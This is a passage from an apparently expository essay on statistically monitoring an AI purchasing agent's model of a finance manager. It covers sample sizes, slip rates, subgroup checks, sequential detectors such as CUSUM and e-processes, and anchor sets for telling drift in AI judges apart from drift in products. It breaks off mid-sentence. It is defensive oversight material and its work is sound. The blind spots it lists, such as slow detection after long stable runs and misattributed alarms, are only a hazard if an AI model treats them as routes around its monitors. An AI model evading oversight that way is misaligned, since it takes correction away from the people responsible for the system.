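1. The company picks 200 past orders, some clear and some borderline. The manager first grades a practice batch, so that her standards can settle.
2. In January she judges the 200 orders in five sessions of 40, at the same time of day. Eight orders in each session come up a second time, well apart and with their details rearranged. That makes 48 questions per session, just below the point at which Anthropic's testers were doing worst.
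3. In April she does the same again, with the orders in the same sequence.
4. For each answer, she says whether it was an easy decision or a close one.
5. After the April sessions, the company shows her some of the orders on which she changed her answer and asks her why.

At one minute per question, the 480 answers take eight hours of her time.

Let $w$ be the share of within-session repeats on which her two answers differ, and $a$ the share of orders on which her first answers in January and April differ. Let $c$ be the share of orders on which she has really changed her view. If her view of an order hasn't changed, her answers differ with probability $w$. If it has reversed, they differ with probability $1-w$, because noise on just one of the two occasions would make them match. So

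$$a = (1-c)\,w + c\,(1-w), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = \frac{a-w}{1-2w}.$$

Suppose she contradicts herself on 8 of the 80 within-session repeats (10%) and on 36 of the 200 orders between January and April (18%). Then the share of orders on which her view really changed is $c = 0.08/0.8 = 10\%$. Someone who looked only at the 18% would think she had changed her mind almost twice as often as she had. A real change on 10% of orders is about enough to raise the agent's error from 5% to 15%.

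With this many repeats, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 20%. The same noise also affects ordinary checks of the model. A model that is wrong on 5% of her settled views would disagree with about 10% of her answers, and one that is wrong on 15% would disagree with about 19%. It therefore takes more fresh answers to detect that the model is out of date.

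If her views and her level of care are the same in both months, she is as likely to switch from approval to refusal as the reverse. Suppose 27 of the 36 changes were from approval to refusal and 9 went the other way. Noise alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 250 times, so she has probably become stricter. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because it tends to produce approvals. If most of the changes had been from refusal to approval, fatigue in the April sessions would be a plausible explanation. The company could then check whether she also approved more orders on their second appearance within a session.

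This test needs at least six changes to pass the usual 5% threshold, and if there are only six, all must go in the same direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrasing in research papers, with 80 repeats hidden among each one's items. One annotator switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The other switched to it twice and never away, which is too few changes for a significant result. Yet on one group of papers, that annotator's rate of "annoying" labels had risen from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days. The test also misses changes that balance out, for example if the manager turns against one supplier and warms to another. Comparing $a$ with $w$ can still detect those.

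Because the repeated orders stay the same, a new mix of purchases can't affect the result. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses the same idea to monitor AI judges, with a fixed set of "anchor" items that the judge scores repeatedly. If the purchasing agent's disagreement rate rises on daily orders but the manager's answers to the repeated orders hold steady, the likely cause is a change in what the company buys.

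The formula treats noise as equally likely on every order, but borderline orders have much more of it, so with enough answers the company should do the calculation separately for easy and close decisions. If the manager remembers her answer from half an hour ago, or is in a bad mood all day, $w$ will be too low and $c$ too high. Repeating some orders two days later would show how much of the difference comes from day-to-day variation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect someone who consistently misreads the question. If the manager takes "approve" to mean "we can afford it" when the company means "we should buy it", her answers may be stable and still mislead the model.

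Asking the manager for her reasons helps when the counts are ambiguous, which is why Keswani and colleagues call for studies that collect reasons. "I misread the price" suggests noise, while "that supplier has let us down twice since" suggests a change of view. Whether the agent should follow that change is a separate question. People's accounts of their own decisions aren't fully reliable. In the kidney study, the people with the most stable answers relied on only a few features but reported that more features mattered. The company should therefore check her explanation against her other answers. If she says she has turned against a supplier, she should also be refusing other orders from it. Once she has seen her two answers to an order side by side, the company should stop repeating that order, because she will probably remember it.

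## How many fresh answers does it take to detect a stale model?

Suppose the company checks the purchasing agent's model of the finance manager once. It picks orders at random from those the agent has already decided, the manager judges each one without seeing the model's prediction, and the company counts how often she disagrees with it. If she judges too few orders, the result will depend mostly on chance. In the simplest case, her answers always match her settled view, and the company knows that the model's error rate was 5% when it was new.

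### The sample-size formula

The check can raise a *false alarm*, reporting that the model is stale when its error is still 5%, or it can miss a model whose error has risen to 15%. The *power* of the check is the probability that it detects a stale model, so a check with 90% power misses one stale model in ten.

Let $p_0$ be the error rate of the new model, $p_1$ the rate the company wants to catch, $\alpha$ the probability of a false alarm, and $1-\beta$ the power. In a sample of $n$ answers, the disagreement rate varies by chance around the true rate $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The alarm threshold $c$ has to be far enough above $p_0$ to make false alarms rare, and far enough below $p_1$ to make misses rare:

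$$c = p_0 + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}, \qquad c = p_1 - z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

Here $z_q$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $q$ of the curve below it. To keep the result short, write $s_0$ for $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ and $s_1$ for $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$. Setting the two expressions for $c$ equal and solving for $n$ gives the one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an engineering statistics handbook:

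$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,s_0 + z_{1-\beta}\,s_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

It is one-sided because the company only wants an alarm if the error goes up. For 5% false alarms and 90% power, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282. Telling 15% from 5% then takes

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.218 + 1.282 \times 0.357}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 67$$

answers, a little over an hour's work at one minute each. The threshold is 9.4%, so the company raises the alarm at seven disagreements.

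NIST applies the formula to a factory manager who wants to know if his defect rate has risen from 10% to 20%, and finds that he needs to sample 102 items. The gap is also ten points, but rates nearer 50% vary more by chance, so detecting the same gap there takes a larger sample.

The bell curve only approximates the distribution of disagreements. An exact calculation for 67 answers and an alarm at seven disagreements gives 5.0% false alarms and 89.3% power, just short of the target. NIST relays a recommendation to correct for this by adding $1/(p_1-p_0)$ to the sample size. This raises the sample to 77 answers and, with an alarm at eight disagreements, gives exact figures of 3.8% false alarms and 90.7% power. No smaller sample strictly meets both targets. The approximation can be less accurate elsewhere. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated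 small tests of AI models and found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

The figure of 67 also depends on knowing the original 5%. If the company has to estimate that from a sample too, it needs about 150 answers from when the model was new and another 150 now.

### Why small changes are expensive

If the company wants to catch a rise from 5% to 7%, the same formula gives 1,175 answers, or almost 20 hours of the manager's time. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. This gap is one-fifth the size of the earlier one, so it should take 25 times as many answers. The actual ratio is about 17.5 because a rate of 7% varies less by chance than a rate of 15%.

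*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same squared difference in its formula for comparing two AI models. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference in their scores takes 969 questions. Earlier work found standard language test sets too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI models, includes a sample-size calculator.

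So before it collects any answers, the company has to decide how large a rise in the error rate is worth detecting. A rise to 7% means 20 extra wrong decisions a day. If most of those are about printer paper, detecting the rise isn't worth 20 hours of a finance manager's time.

### When the manager's own answers are noisy

People often contradict themselves, as the kidney studies showed, so some disagreements will be the manager's slips. Suppose she answers against her own settled view 10% of the time, whichever way that view goes. When the model is right about her view, a slip creates a disagreement. When the model is wrong, a slip hides one. If the model's true error is $p$, the disagreement rate she produces is

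$$0.10\,(1-p) + 0.90\,p = 0.10 + 0.80\,p.$$

The company now has to tell 22% from 14% instead of 15% from 5%. That takes about 190 answers, nearly three times as many as before. Narrowing the gap from ten points to eight multiplies the sample by $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6. The rest of the increase comes from the larger chance variation at higher rates.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction based on this relation to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the relation to AI judges that grade other AI models, and allow the two kinds of slip to have different rates. The company may need to do the same, because a tired manager tends to approve. Her slips would hide wrong approvals more often than wrong refusals.

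In the invented test with repeated orders, the manager contradicted herself on 10% of repeats, so her slip rate was only about 5%. At that rate, the check takes about 122 answers. The table gives the number of answers needed to detect a rise from 5%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power.

| Error to catch | No slips | 10% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 90 |
| 15% | 67 | 190 |
| 10% | 221 | 707 |
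| 7% | 1,175 | 4,191 |

Medical studies also need more patients when some diagnoses are wrong. In *Stroke aetiological classification reliability and effect on trial sample size*, a trial that needs 392 patients when doctors classify every stroke correctly needs 444 if they get 5% wrong and 663 if they get 20% wrong. The increase is far larger in a genetic example about Alzheimer's disease from *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, where the minimum number of cases rises from 484 with perfect diagnosis to 10,187 when both misclassification rates are 15%.

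The company could ask her about each order three times and take the majority answer. If the slips were independent, this would cut her effective slip rate to 2.8%, and 94 orders would be enough. But that would require 282 answers, so asking her once about each of 190 different orders is a better use of her time.

More answers can't make up for a wrong estimate of the slip rate. Suppose the company assumes 10% and the truth is 15%. A model that is as good as new would then disagree with the manager's answers 18.5% of the time. With 190 answers the alarm threshold is about 18%, so more than half of such checks would end in a false alarm. A larger sample would make this worse, because the threshold would move down towards 14%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about people who grade AI answers in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They find that past some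 point, uncertainty about the graders limits the result, however many answers they grade. The manager should therefore spend part of her time on repeated orders, which measure her slips.

### What a clean sheet proves

Sometimes the manager won't disagree at all. The usual bell-curve formula is useless here, because it gives an error rate of zero with a margin of zero. A better method is to find the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce no disagreements. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ agreements in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

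$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*: with no disagreements in $n$ answers, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

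Sixty answers in a row that match the model's predictions show only that its error rate is below about 5%. This is strong evidence against an error rate of 15%, but the manager would need to agree 300 times in a row to show that the rate is below 1%.

It is a mistake to treat the bound as an estimate, because it is a pessimistic limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds, chosen out of caution, can backfire in later calculations about costs. If the company multiplied 5% by 1,000 orders a day, it would budget for 50 mistakes a day, which is probably far too many. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining bounds makes the pessimism worse. Suppose the company has 20 equally common kinds of order and gets 60 clean answers on each. The average of the 20 bounds is still 5%, but pooling all 1,200 clean answers gives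 a bound of 0.25% on the overall error rate.

A perfect score can also be suspicious. If the manager makes a mistake on 10% of orders, even a perfect model would match her decisions on all 60 orders only about once in 560 tries. More likely, she can see the predictions and is going along with them.

### A change confined to one kind of order

So far the error has risen by the same amount everywhere, or the company has cared only about the average. But a change of view usually concerns something in particular. Suppose software subscriptions make up 5% of orders, and the manager turns against them so that the model's error on software goes from 5% to 60%. On everything else it stays at 5%. The overall error rises to

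$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 7.75\%.$$

To detect this in a random sample of all orders, the company needs about 650 answers, of which only about 32 concern software. If it samples only software orders, it needs just five answers and raises an alarm if the model gets two or more wrong. The probability of an alarm is 2.3% if the model is still 95% accurate on software, and 91% if its accuracy has fallen to 40%.

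Researchers who monitor other kinds of prediction have made the same point. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) describes a model that predicts people's incomes. When the pay of young women in the private sector rises, the model becomes much less accurate for them, but its overall accuracy barely changes because they are only about 10% of the population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter, but it can hide a harmful drop for one group of patients.

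But the company doesn't know in advance that software is the problem. If it has 20 categories and runs the five-answer test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% equally among the 20 tests, allowing each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The company then needs only nine answers per category and raises an alarm if four or more are errors. The chance of a false alarm is 0.06% in any one category and 1.3% across all 20, and the test has a 90% chance of detecting a rise in a category's error rate to 60%. This takes 180 answers in total, compared with 650 for the pooled sample.

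Noise in the manager's answers widens the difference between the pooled and per-category tests. If the manager answers wrongly 10% of the time, the pooled test needs about 2,250 answers. For the per-category test, 18 answers per category (360 in total) is still enough, with an alarm at eight disagreements.

Nine answers per category are enough to detect only a large change. If the error rate on software rose from 5% to 15%, a corrected test would need about 115 software answers to detect it, or 2,300 answers to cover all 20 categories. But if the error rate rose to 15% in every category, the company could detect it by adding up the errors in the 180 answers it already has. When each category holds 5% of orders, an alarm at 16 total errors catches such a rise more than 99% of the time and raises the false alarm rate by only about two percentage points. The company should run both tests on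 the same answers.

If the categories differ in size, nine answers from each no longer represent the orders as a whole, so the company has to weight each category's error by its share of orders. Even then, the overall figure is less precise than if the company had sampled each category in proportion to its size. Choi and colleagues tested this by estimating the accuracy of an AI model, GPT-5.5, from 200 checked answers, grouped by how confident the model had been. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, and by 2.5 when they checked in proportion to the groups' sizes.

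The test also works only if the company has chosen categories that group together the orders the model now gets wrong. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* raises this limitation for medical models. If the manager has turned against one supplier whose orders are spread evenly over all 20 categories, the error in each rises to only 7.75%, and nine answers won't reveal it. The company can't test every possible grouping either, because with ten yes-or-no facts about each order, there are 59,048 ways to define a group by one or more of them. Singh and colleagues limit the search by having an expert decide in advance the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance worth finding.

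### Unequal costs, rare disasters and linked answers

The disagreement rate counts every mistake equally. If the agent wrongly refuses a box of pens, somebody complains and reorders, but the company may be stuck with a five-year lease that the agent wrongly approves. A model's error rate could stay at 5% while its mistakes shifted from pens to leases, and none of the tests above would detect the change. The company could treat expensive orders as a separate category with a lower limit on error.

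The company should also set the two error rates according to how much harm each error does. The usual choice of 5% false alarms and 90% power is stricter about false alarms than about misses, but a false alarm may take up an afternoon of the manager's time, while a missed stale model keeps making 100 extra wrong decisions a day. Raising the power to 99% takes 142 answers.

The tests so far assume that the model is sound until the answers show otherwise, so a company that collects only five answers will almost never get an alarm. Feng and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that an AI model's failure rate is too high, and certify the model only if the data rule that out. For the purchasing agent, the company could assume an error of 15% or more until the manager's answers show that it is lower. If slips are negligible, this takes 76 answers, and the model passes with six disagreements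 or fewer. A model with 15% error would pass 5% of the time, and one with 5% error would fail about 9% of the time. This is barely more work than before, and if the manager is too busy to answer, the model loses its approval by default. This seems the better rule for a system that spends money without asking.

Neither version protects against very rare disasters. Suppose one order in 10,000 is a fraud that could ruin the company, or one every ten days at 1,000 orders a day. A random sample of 67 orders has less than a 1% chance of including one. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 answers to be 95% sure of including one, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. So the company has to look for such cases deliberately or invent them.

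All the formulas also assume that the answers are independent, but answers are often correlated. The manager may judge ten orders in one sitting just after reading an alarming budget report, or all ten may come from the supplier she has turned against. Survey statisticians use the *design effect* to measure how many times more answers this correlation makes necessary. *GYROval* gives it as $1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$, where $\bar n$ is the average number of answers in a batch and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same batch. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the company needs 188 answers instead of 67 independent ones.

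Correlations in real data can have a larger effect. Miller recalculated the uncertainty of AI models' scores on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, and found it was three times as large as the naive formula gives. Making up for that would take about nine times as many questions. The correction is also unreliable when there are few batches, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. At ten answers a batch, 188 answers make only 19 batches. The manager would do better to judge four orders a day for 47 days than all 188 in a week, as long as her views don't change in the meantime.

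## How can the answers be tested continuously without repeated false alarms?

The 67-answer check has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the company runs it once. But the finance manager could change her mind on any day, so the company will want to keep checking. If it runs a separate 67-answer check every month for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%, even if the model stays as accurate as it was when new.

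Testing after every answer causes even more false alarms. *Who Drifted* measured this for a common way of monitoring AI judges. The method compares recent scores with a baseline, using an ordinary test at the 5% level, and repeats the test whenever a new score arrives. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of the simulated streams on one dataset and 67% on another. In 16 of the 60 runs with a real change on the first dataset, the alarm came before the change.

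The 5% applies to a single look at the data. Each further look is another opportunity for the disagreement rate to cross the threshold by chance, and a single crossing triggers an alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated an ordinary test designed to have an error rate of at most 10%. The error rate stayed within that limit when they looked once, but quickly exceeded it when they looked repeatedly as the data came in.

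The company could divide the permitted 5% among all the looks it will ever take, as it did with the 20 categories of order. Podkopaev and Ramdas find that this works but makes real changes much harder to detect. This is because successive looks share nearly all their data, and the correction doesn't account for that overlap.

### A running score

A better approach keeps a single score and updates it after each fresh answer. The score starts at 1. Each answer multiplies it by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that answer is if the model is stale than if it is new. With error rates of 15% and 5%, and ignoring the manager's slips for now,

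$$\text{disagreement: } \frac{0.15}{0.05} = 3, \qquad \text{agreement: } \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.895.$$

So about ten agreements cancel one disagreement. The score typically shrinks by about 5% per answer while the model is as good as it was when new, and grows by about 7% per answer once the model is stale. The methods below differ mainly in when they stop and what they do with a low score.

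### Wald's test: stop as soon as the answer is clear

The statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test* in 1945. It stops when the score reaches an upper limit, which means "stale", or a lower limit, which means "sound". For a false-alarm probability $\alpha$ of 5% and a miss probability $\beta$ of 10%, Wald's limits are

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \approx 0.105.$$

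Three disagreements in a row raise the score to 27 and end the test with an alarm, while twenty-one agreements in a row clear the model.

The average length of the test can be estimated as the average logarithm of the final score divided by the average change in the logarithm per answer. This gives about 34 answers if the model is stale and 39 if it is sound, compared with 67 for the fixed sample. The true averages are a little higher because a disagreement triples the score and usually takes it well past 18. Some runs can take more than 67 answers. The test is slowest when the true error is around 9%, because the score then has no tendency to rise or fall, but it still takes only about 53 answers on average.

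Wald's test suits a company that wants to know whether the model is stale now. It won't detect a later change, because it ends once the model passes. If the company started a new test after each pass, it would get a false alarm about once in 20 tests, or roughly every 800 answers.

### E-processes: one false-alarm budget for life

Suppose the company removes the lower limit, lets the score run forever, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. The chance of *ever* getting a false alarm is then at most 5%, however often the company checks the score.

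This follows from *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Think of the score as money in a betting game that starts with a stake of 1. If the model's error is still 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 0.895 = 1,$$

so the game is fair, and no rule for when to quit can make the average payout more than the stake. Now suppose a gambler quits on reaching 20. If that happened with a probability above 5%, the average payout would be more than $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, which is impossible in a fair game. If the true error is below 5%, the game is worse than fair and the limit is even harder to reach.

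Statisticians call such a score an *e-process*. More generally, an e-process is any score that can't go below zero and that, when nothing is wrong, has an average of at most 1 whatever rule decides when to stop. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

If the model is stale from the start, this score takes about 43 answers to reach the limit of 20. But it reacts slowly to a late change. After 1,000 answers from a sound model, the score has typically fallen to about $10^{-22}$. If the manager changes her mind at that point, the score takes about 765 more answers to reach the limit.

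A more careful e-process can reduce this delay. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) describe starting a new score at every answer and dividing the original stake of 1 among all the scores. If the score that starts at answer $j$ gets a stake of $1/(j(j+1))$, the stakes add up to 1 and the lifetime guarantee still holds. The delay after 1,000 sound answers falls from 765 to about 240. It still grows with the time the model has been sound, but only logarithmically. A company that insists on a 5% limit for the model's whole life can't avoid this growth.

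### CUSUM: forget the good times

The other option is to accept occasional false alarms and limit how often they happen. The usual measure is the *average run length*, which is the average number of answers until a false alarm when the model is sound.

The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the same multipliers but resets the score to 1 whenever it would fall below 1. This amounts to starting a new Wald test whenever the evidence favours a sound model. Past agreements therefore can't leave the score below 1, where later disagreements would first have to bring it back up.

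A short sequence of answers shows the difference. Suppose the manager agrees with the model ten times, and then some of her next six answers agree with it and some disagree.

| Answer | Score without a floor | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 agreements | 0.33 | 1 |
| Disagreement | 0.99 | 3 |
| Agreement | 0.88 | 2.68 |
| Disagreement | 2.65 | 8.05 |
| Disagreement | 7.94 | 24.2 |
| Agreement | 7.11 | 21.6 |
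| Disagreement | 21.3 | 64.8 |

On the last answer, the score without a floor passes both 18 and 20, so Wald's test and the e-process would both raise an alarm. If there had been 100 agreements at the start instead of ten, the CUSUM would still end at 64.8, but the other score would end at about 0.001. (Wald's test would have cleared the model and stopped long before then.)

The CUSUM needs a higher limit than 20 because it returns to 1 so often and gets many more chances to climb. Shin and colleagues prove that an alarm at a score of $T$ gives an average run length of at least $T$. The delay after a change is then roughly

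$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log T}{D}, \qquad D = 0.15 \log 3 + 0.85 \log 0.895 \approx 0.070,$$

with natural logarithms. $D$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the stale and the new rates, and it equals the average rise in the logarithm of the score per answer once the model is stale. For at most one false alarm per 10,000 answers on average, the delay is $9.21/0.070$, or about 131 answers. If the manager gives 20 fresh answers a day, that is one false alarm in 500 working days or more, and a delay of about a week and a half.

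Because the delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, making them ten times rarer adds only 33 answers to it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, gives an example of the opposite trade. A CUSUM took 60 observations to detect a very small shift, and halving its limit would have made it faster but also caused a false alarm long before the shift.

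The survey also reports that when both rates are known, a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same frequency of false alarms. But the delay formula approaches the true delay only as false alarms become very rare, and Shin and colleagues warn that a limit of $T$ may be very conservative for CUSUM. A closer calculation for these two rates suggests that a limit of 10,000 gives about one false alarm per 300,000 answers. A limit of about 330 would be enough for one per 10,000, and would cut the delay to about 75 answers. The company can check such a limit by simulation before relying on it.

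Limiting how often false alarms happen seems the better choice for an overseer model. Most managers will change their minds or leave eventually, so the company needs to react as quickly in the third year as in the first. A false alarm every year or two takes some of the manager's time, but waiting for 765 answers could lead to thousands of wrong orders.

### When nobody knows how stale the model will get

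The multipliers of 3 and 0.895 assume that the error will jump to exactly 15%. A bigger jump causes no trouble because the score rises faster. But the score tends to fall whenever the true error is below 9.2%, so a rise to 7% could go unnoticed for thousands of answers.

Shin and colleagues solve this by running several scores at once and averaging them. The company might run four CUSUM scores, built for stale rates of 7%, 10%, 15% and 30%. The average run length guarantee still holds for the averaged score. Averaging adds little delay, because the average must reach the limit once any one of the four scores reaches four times the limit. For a rise to 15%, it adds at most about 20 answers to the 131. For a rise to 7%, the total delay is about 2,800 answers, mainly because any method needs many answers to detect a small change.

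They call a score of this kind an *e-detector*. It combines e-processes started at every answer, either by taking the largest, as CUSUM does, or by adding them up. When both methods use the same limit, they recommend adding, because it always gives an alarm at least as early. They demonstrate the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. With a limit that allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned.

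Podkopaev and Ramdas's method doesn't require choosing a stale rate. The company calculates an upper bound on the model's original error from a sample of answers collected when the model was new. As fresh answers come in, it updates a lower bound on the current error that stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than an agreed tolerance. The company chooses a level $\delta$, and the chance of ever raising an alarm while the error stays within the tolerance is at most $\delta$, even if the error changes gradually.

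The tolerance is designed to ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, an image model was trained on clean handwritten digits and then given distorted ones. Only one kind of distortion, which included moving the digit within the image, consistently raised the error enough to trigger an alarm, even though it looked the mildest to a human. Changes in the manager's views could also matter more or less than they appear to. For example, a dramatic new opinion about company cars doesn't matter if the agent never orders cars.

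But the tolerance can make the method slow. In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a tolerance of five percentage points, and uncertainty about the original error added about 2.5 more. With the same margins, the purchasing agent's company would have to show that the error is above 12.5%. Even a single ordinary test needs about 1,600 answers to tell an error rate of 15% from one of 12.5%. The method also allows a fixed limit on the error. With a limit of 10%, the single test needs about 360 answers, and continuous monitoring would need more.

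The version of this method that allows gradual change can also be slow to detect a late change, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the error jumps from 5% to 15% after 1,000 answers, the average doesn't reach 10% until another 1,000 answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that starting a separate test at every answer turns the method into a change detector. The lifetime guarantee is then replaced by a guarantee that the average number of answers before a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$.

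*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) makes the fewest assumptions: it does not require knowing the error rate before or after the change. Its method calculates one plausible range for the error rate by working forwards from the first answer, and another by working backwards from the latest. If nothing has changed, both ranges should contain the same true error rate, so the method raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. If each range has a failure probability of $\alpha$, the average run length before a false alarm is at least $1/(2\alpha) - 3/2$.

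The average delay grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, as the sample size does for a single test. In one trial, the average of a series of measurements with a standard deviation of 1 rose from 0 to 0.4 after observation 800, and the alarm came at observation 1,264, a delay of 464. By the CUSUM formula, a detector given both averages in advance would need only about 86 observations, with one false alarm per 1,000 observations. One trial can't establish the typical difference, but a method that has to estimate both averages from the data will inevitably be slower. It also needs a reasonably long record from before the change. But it estimates when the change happened and how large it was, so the company would know which of the manager's answers are out of date.

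The purchasing agent's company knows the original error fairly well and can say which increases matter, so an average of a few CUSUM scores seems the best of these options here.

### Slips and bad days

The multipliers must also account for the manager's slips. At a slip rate of 5%, she disagrees with a new model on 9.5% of orders and with a stale one on 18.5%. The multipliers become 1.95 and 0.90, and the delay rises from 131 answers to about 243.

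Getting the slip rate wrong matters more in continuous testing than in a single test, because the error builds up. Suppose the company assumes a slip rate of 5% when it is actually 10%. A model that is still as accurate as when it was new then disagrees with her 14% of the time, and the score tends to rise even though the model hasn't gotten worse. False alarms would come roughly every 1,000 answers instead of every 10,000 or more.

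Not all of these methods require independent answers. The guarantee for e-detectors needs only that, while the model is sound, the chance of a disagreement on the next answer never exceeds the assumed rate, given everything that came before. A bad day breaks this condition. If the manager is irritable every Monday and disagrees 15% of the time on that day, the score climbs all day, even if her average over the week is 5%. Spreading her answers over many days also helps with this.

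### Anchors: finding out who moved

An alarm shows that the manager and the model disagree more than they used to, but not why. *Who Drifted* addresses a similar problem with AI judges. When a judge's scores for an AI product fall, either the product has become worse or the company that supplies the judge has changed the judge without notice.

The proposed solution is an *anchor set* of 200 old items with human ratings. After every five items from the product, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor, and an e-process monitors the gap between its scores and the human ratings. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can shift this gap. A second e-process monitors the product. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards (the *guard window*), the method attributes the change to the judge. If only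 the product monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product.

The experiments used streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. In the first test, a newer and slightly more lenient AI model replaced the judge. On ratings of AI assistants' answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, with a typical delay of 498 items, or about 100 anchors. On ratings of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. It never attributed the change to the product, but this is partly because the product monitor detects only falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them.

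In a second, harder test, the experimenters told the judge to be stricter, which made the product look worse than it was. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the assistants' answers and in all 120 on the summaries. With a window of only 50 items, it wrongly identified the product in 29 of the 120 runs on the assistants' answers. In half of all the runs, the product had also become worse and "judge" still counted as the right answer, so an alarm about the judge doesn't mean that the product is fine.

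These results are encouraging, but they cover only two real changes to a judge, repeated many times on resampled data. Each change also came after only about 60 anchor scores, so the experiments don't show how quickly the e-process would detect a change after years without one.

### Re-asking old questions when the person may have changed

In that study, the human ratings are fixed and the machine may change, whereas for the purchasing agent, the model stays the same and the person changes.

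Suppose the company keeps 200 old orders with the answers the manager gave in January, and runs the model on them again in April. If the model has not changed, it makes the same predictions and matches her January answers as well as before, however much she has changed since. This check could therefore show a perfect result while the agent makes 150 wrong decisions a day. It would still catch a different problem, such as a software supplier updating the language model that the overseer model runs on.

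To detect a change in the manager, the company has to ask *her* about the old orders again, as in the January and April sessions. *Who Drifted* recommends something similar, collecting new human ratings from time to time because the old ones can go out of date. There, the new ratings keep the measuring instrument accurate, whereas for an overseer model, the difference between the old and new answers measures how the overseer has changed.

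Together, the old and new orders can help to explain an alarm:

| What has changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions on old orders | Somebody has altered the model |
| The manager's answers to old orders, by more than her usual inconsistency | The manager's views or circumstances |
| The disagreement rate on new orders, with both of the above steady | The kinds of order coming in |

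The company could also run a CUSUM on the re-asked orders, but this is harder with a person than with an AI judge. The judge can score the same 200 anchors repeatedly for a fraction of a cent each. The manager needs a minute for each order, and after a few rounds she will remember them. Suppose her contradiction rate rises from 10% to 18%, as it did in the January and April sessions. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 answers would take about 310 re-asked orders to detect the change, more than the whole set.

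It would be more practical to run the CUSUM on new orders and save the old ones until it raises an alarm. A single test to distinguish an 18% contradiction rate from a 10% one, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, takes about 150 re-asked orders, or two and a half hours of the manager's time. Asking about only 20 would be risky, because she would contradict herself on about two if her views were the same and on three or four if they had changed. Too little evidence can lead to the wrong diagnosis. In one set of runs in the anchor experiments, a simulated change made the judge much stricter and left the product the same. The method used 50 anchors but scored only one after every 20 items, and it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

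## How often should the overseer be asked, and about which cases?

The CUSUM test needs about 131 fresh answers to detect a rise in the purchasing agent's error from 5% to 15%. How long that takes depends on the audit rate. If a test needs $n$ answers and the company collects one on a share $q$ of decisions, then

$$\text{delay in decisions} = \frac{n}{q}, \qquad \text{extra errors} = (p_1 - p_0)\,\frac{n}{q},$$

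where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the error rates before and after the change. At 1,000 orders a day, this gives:

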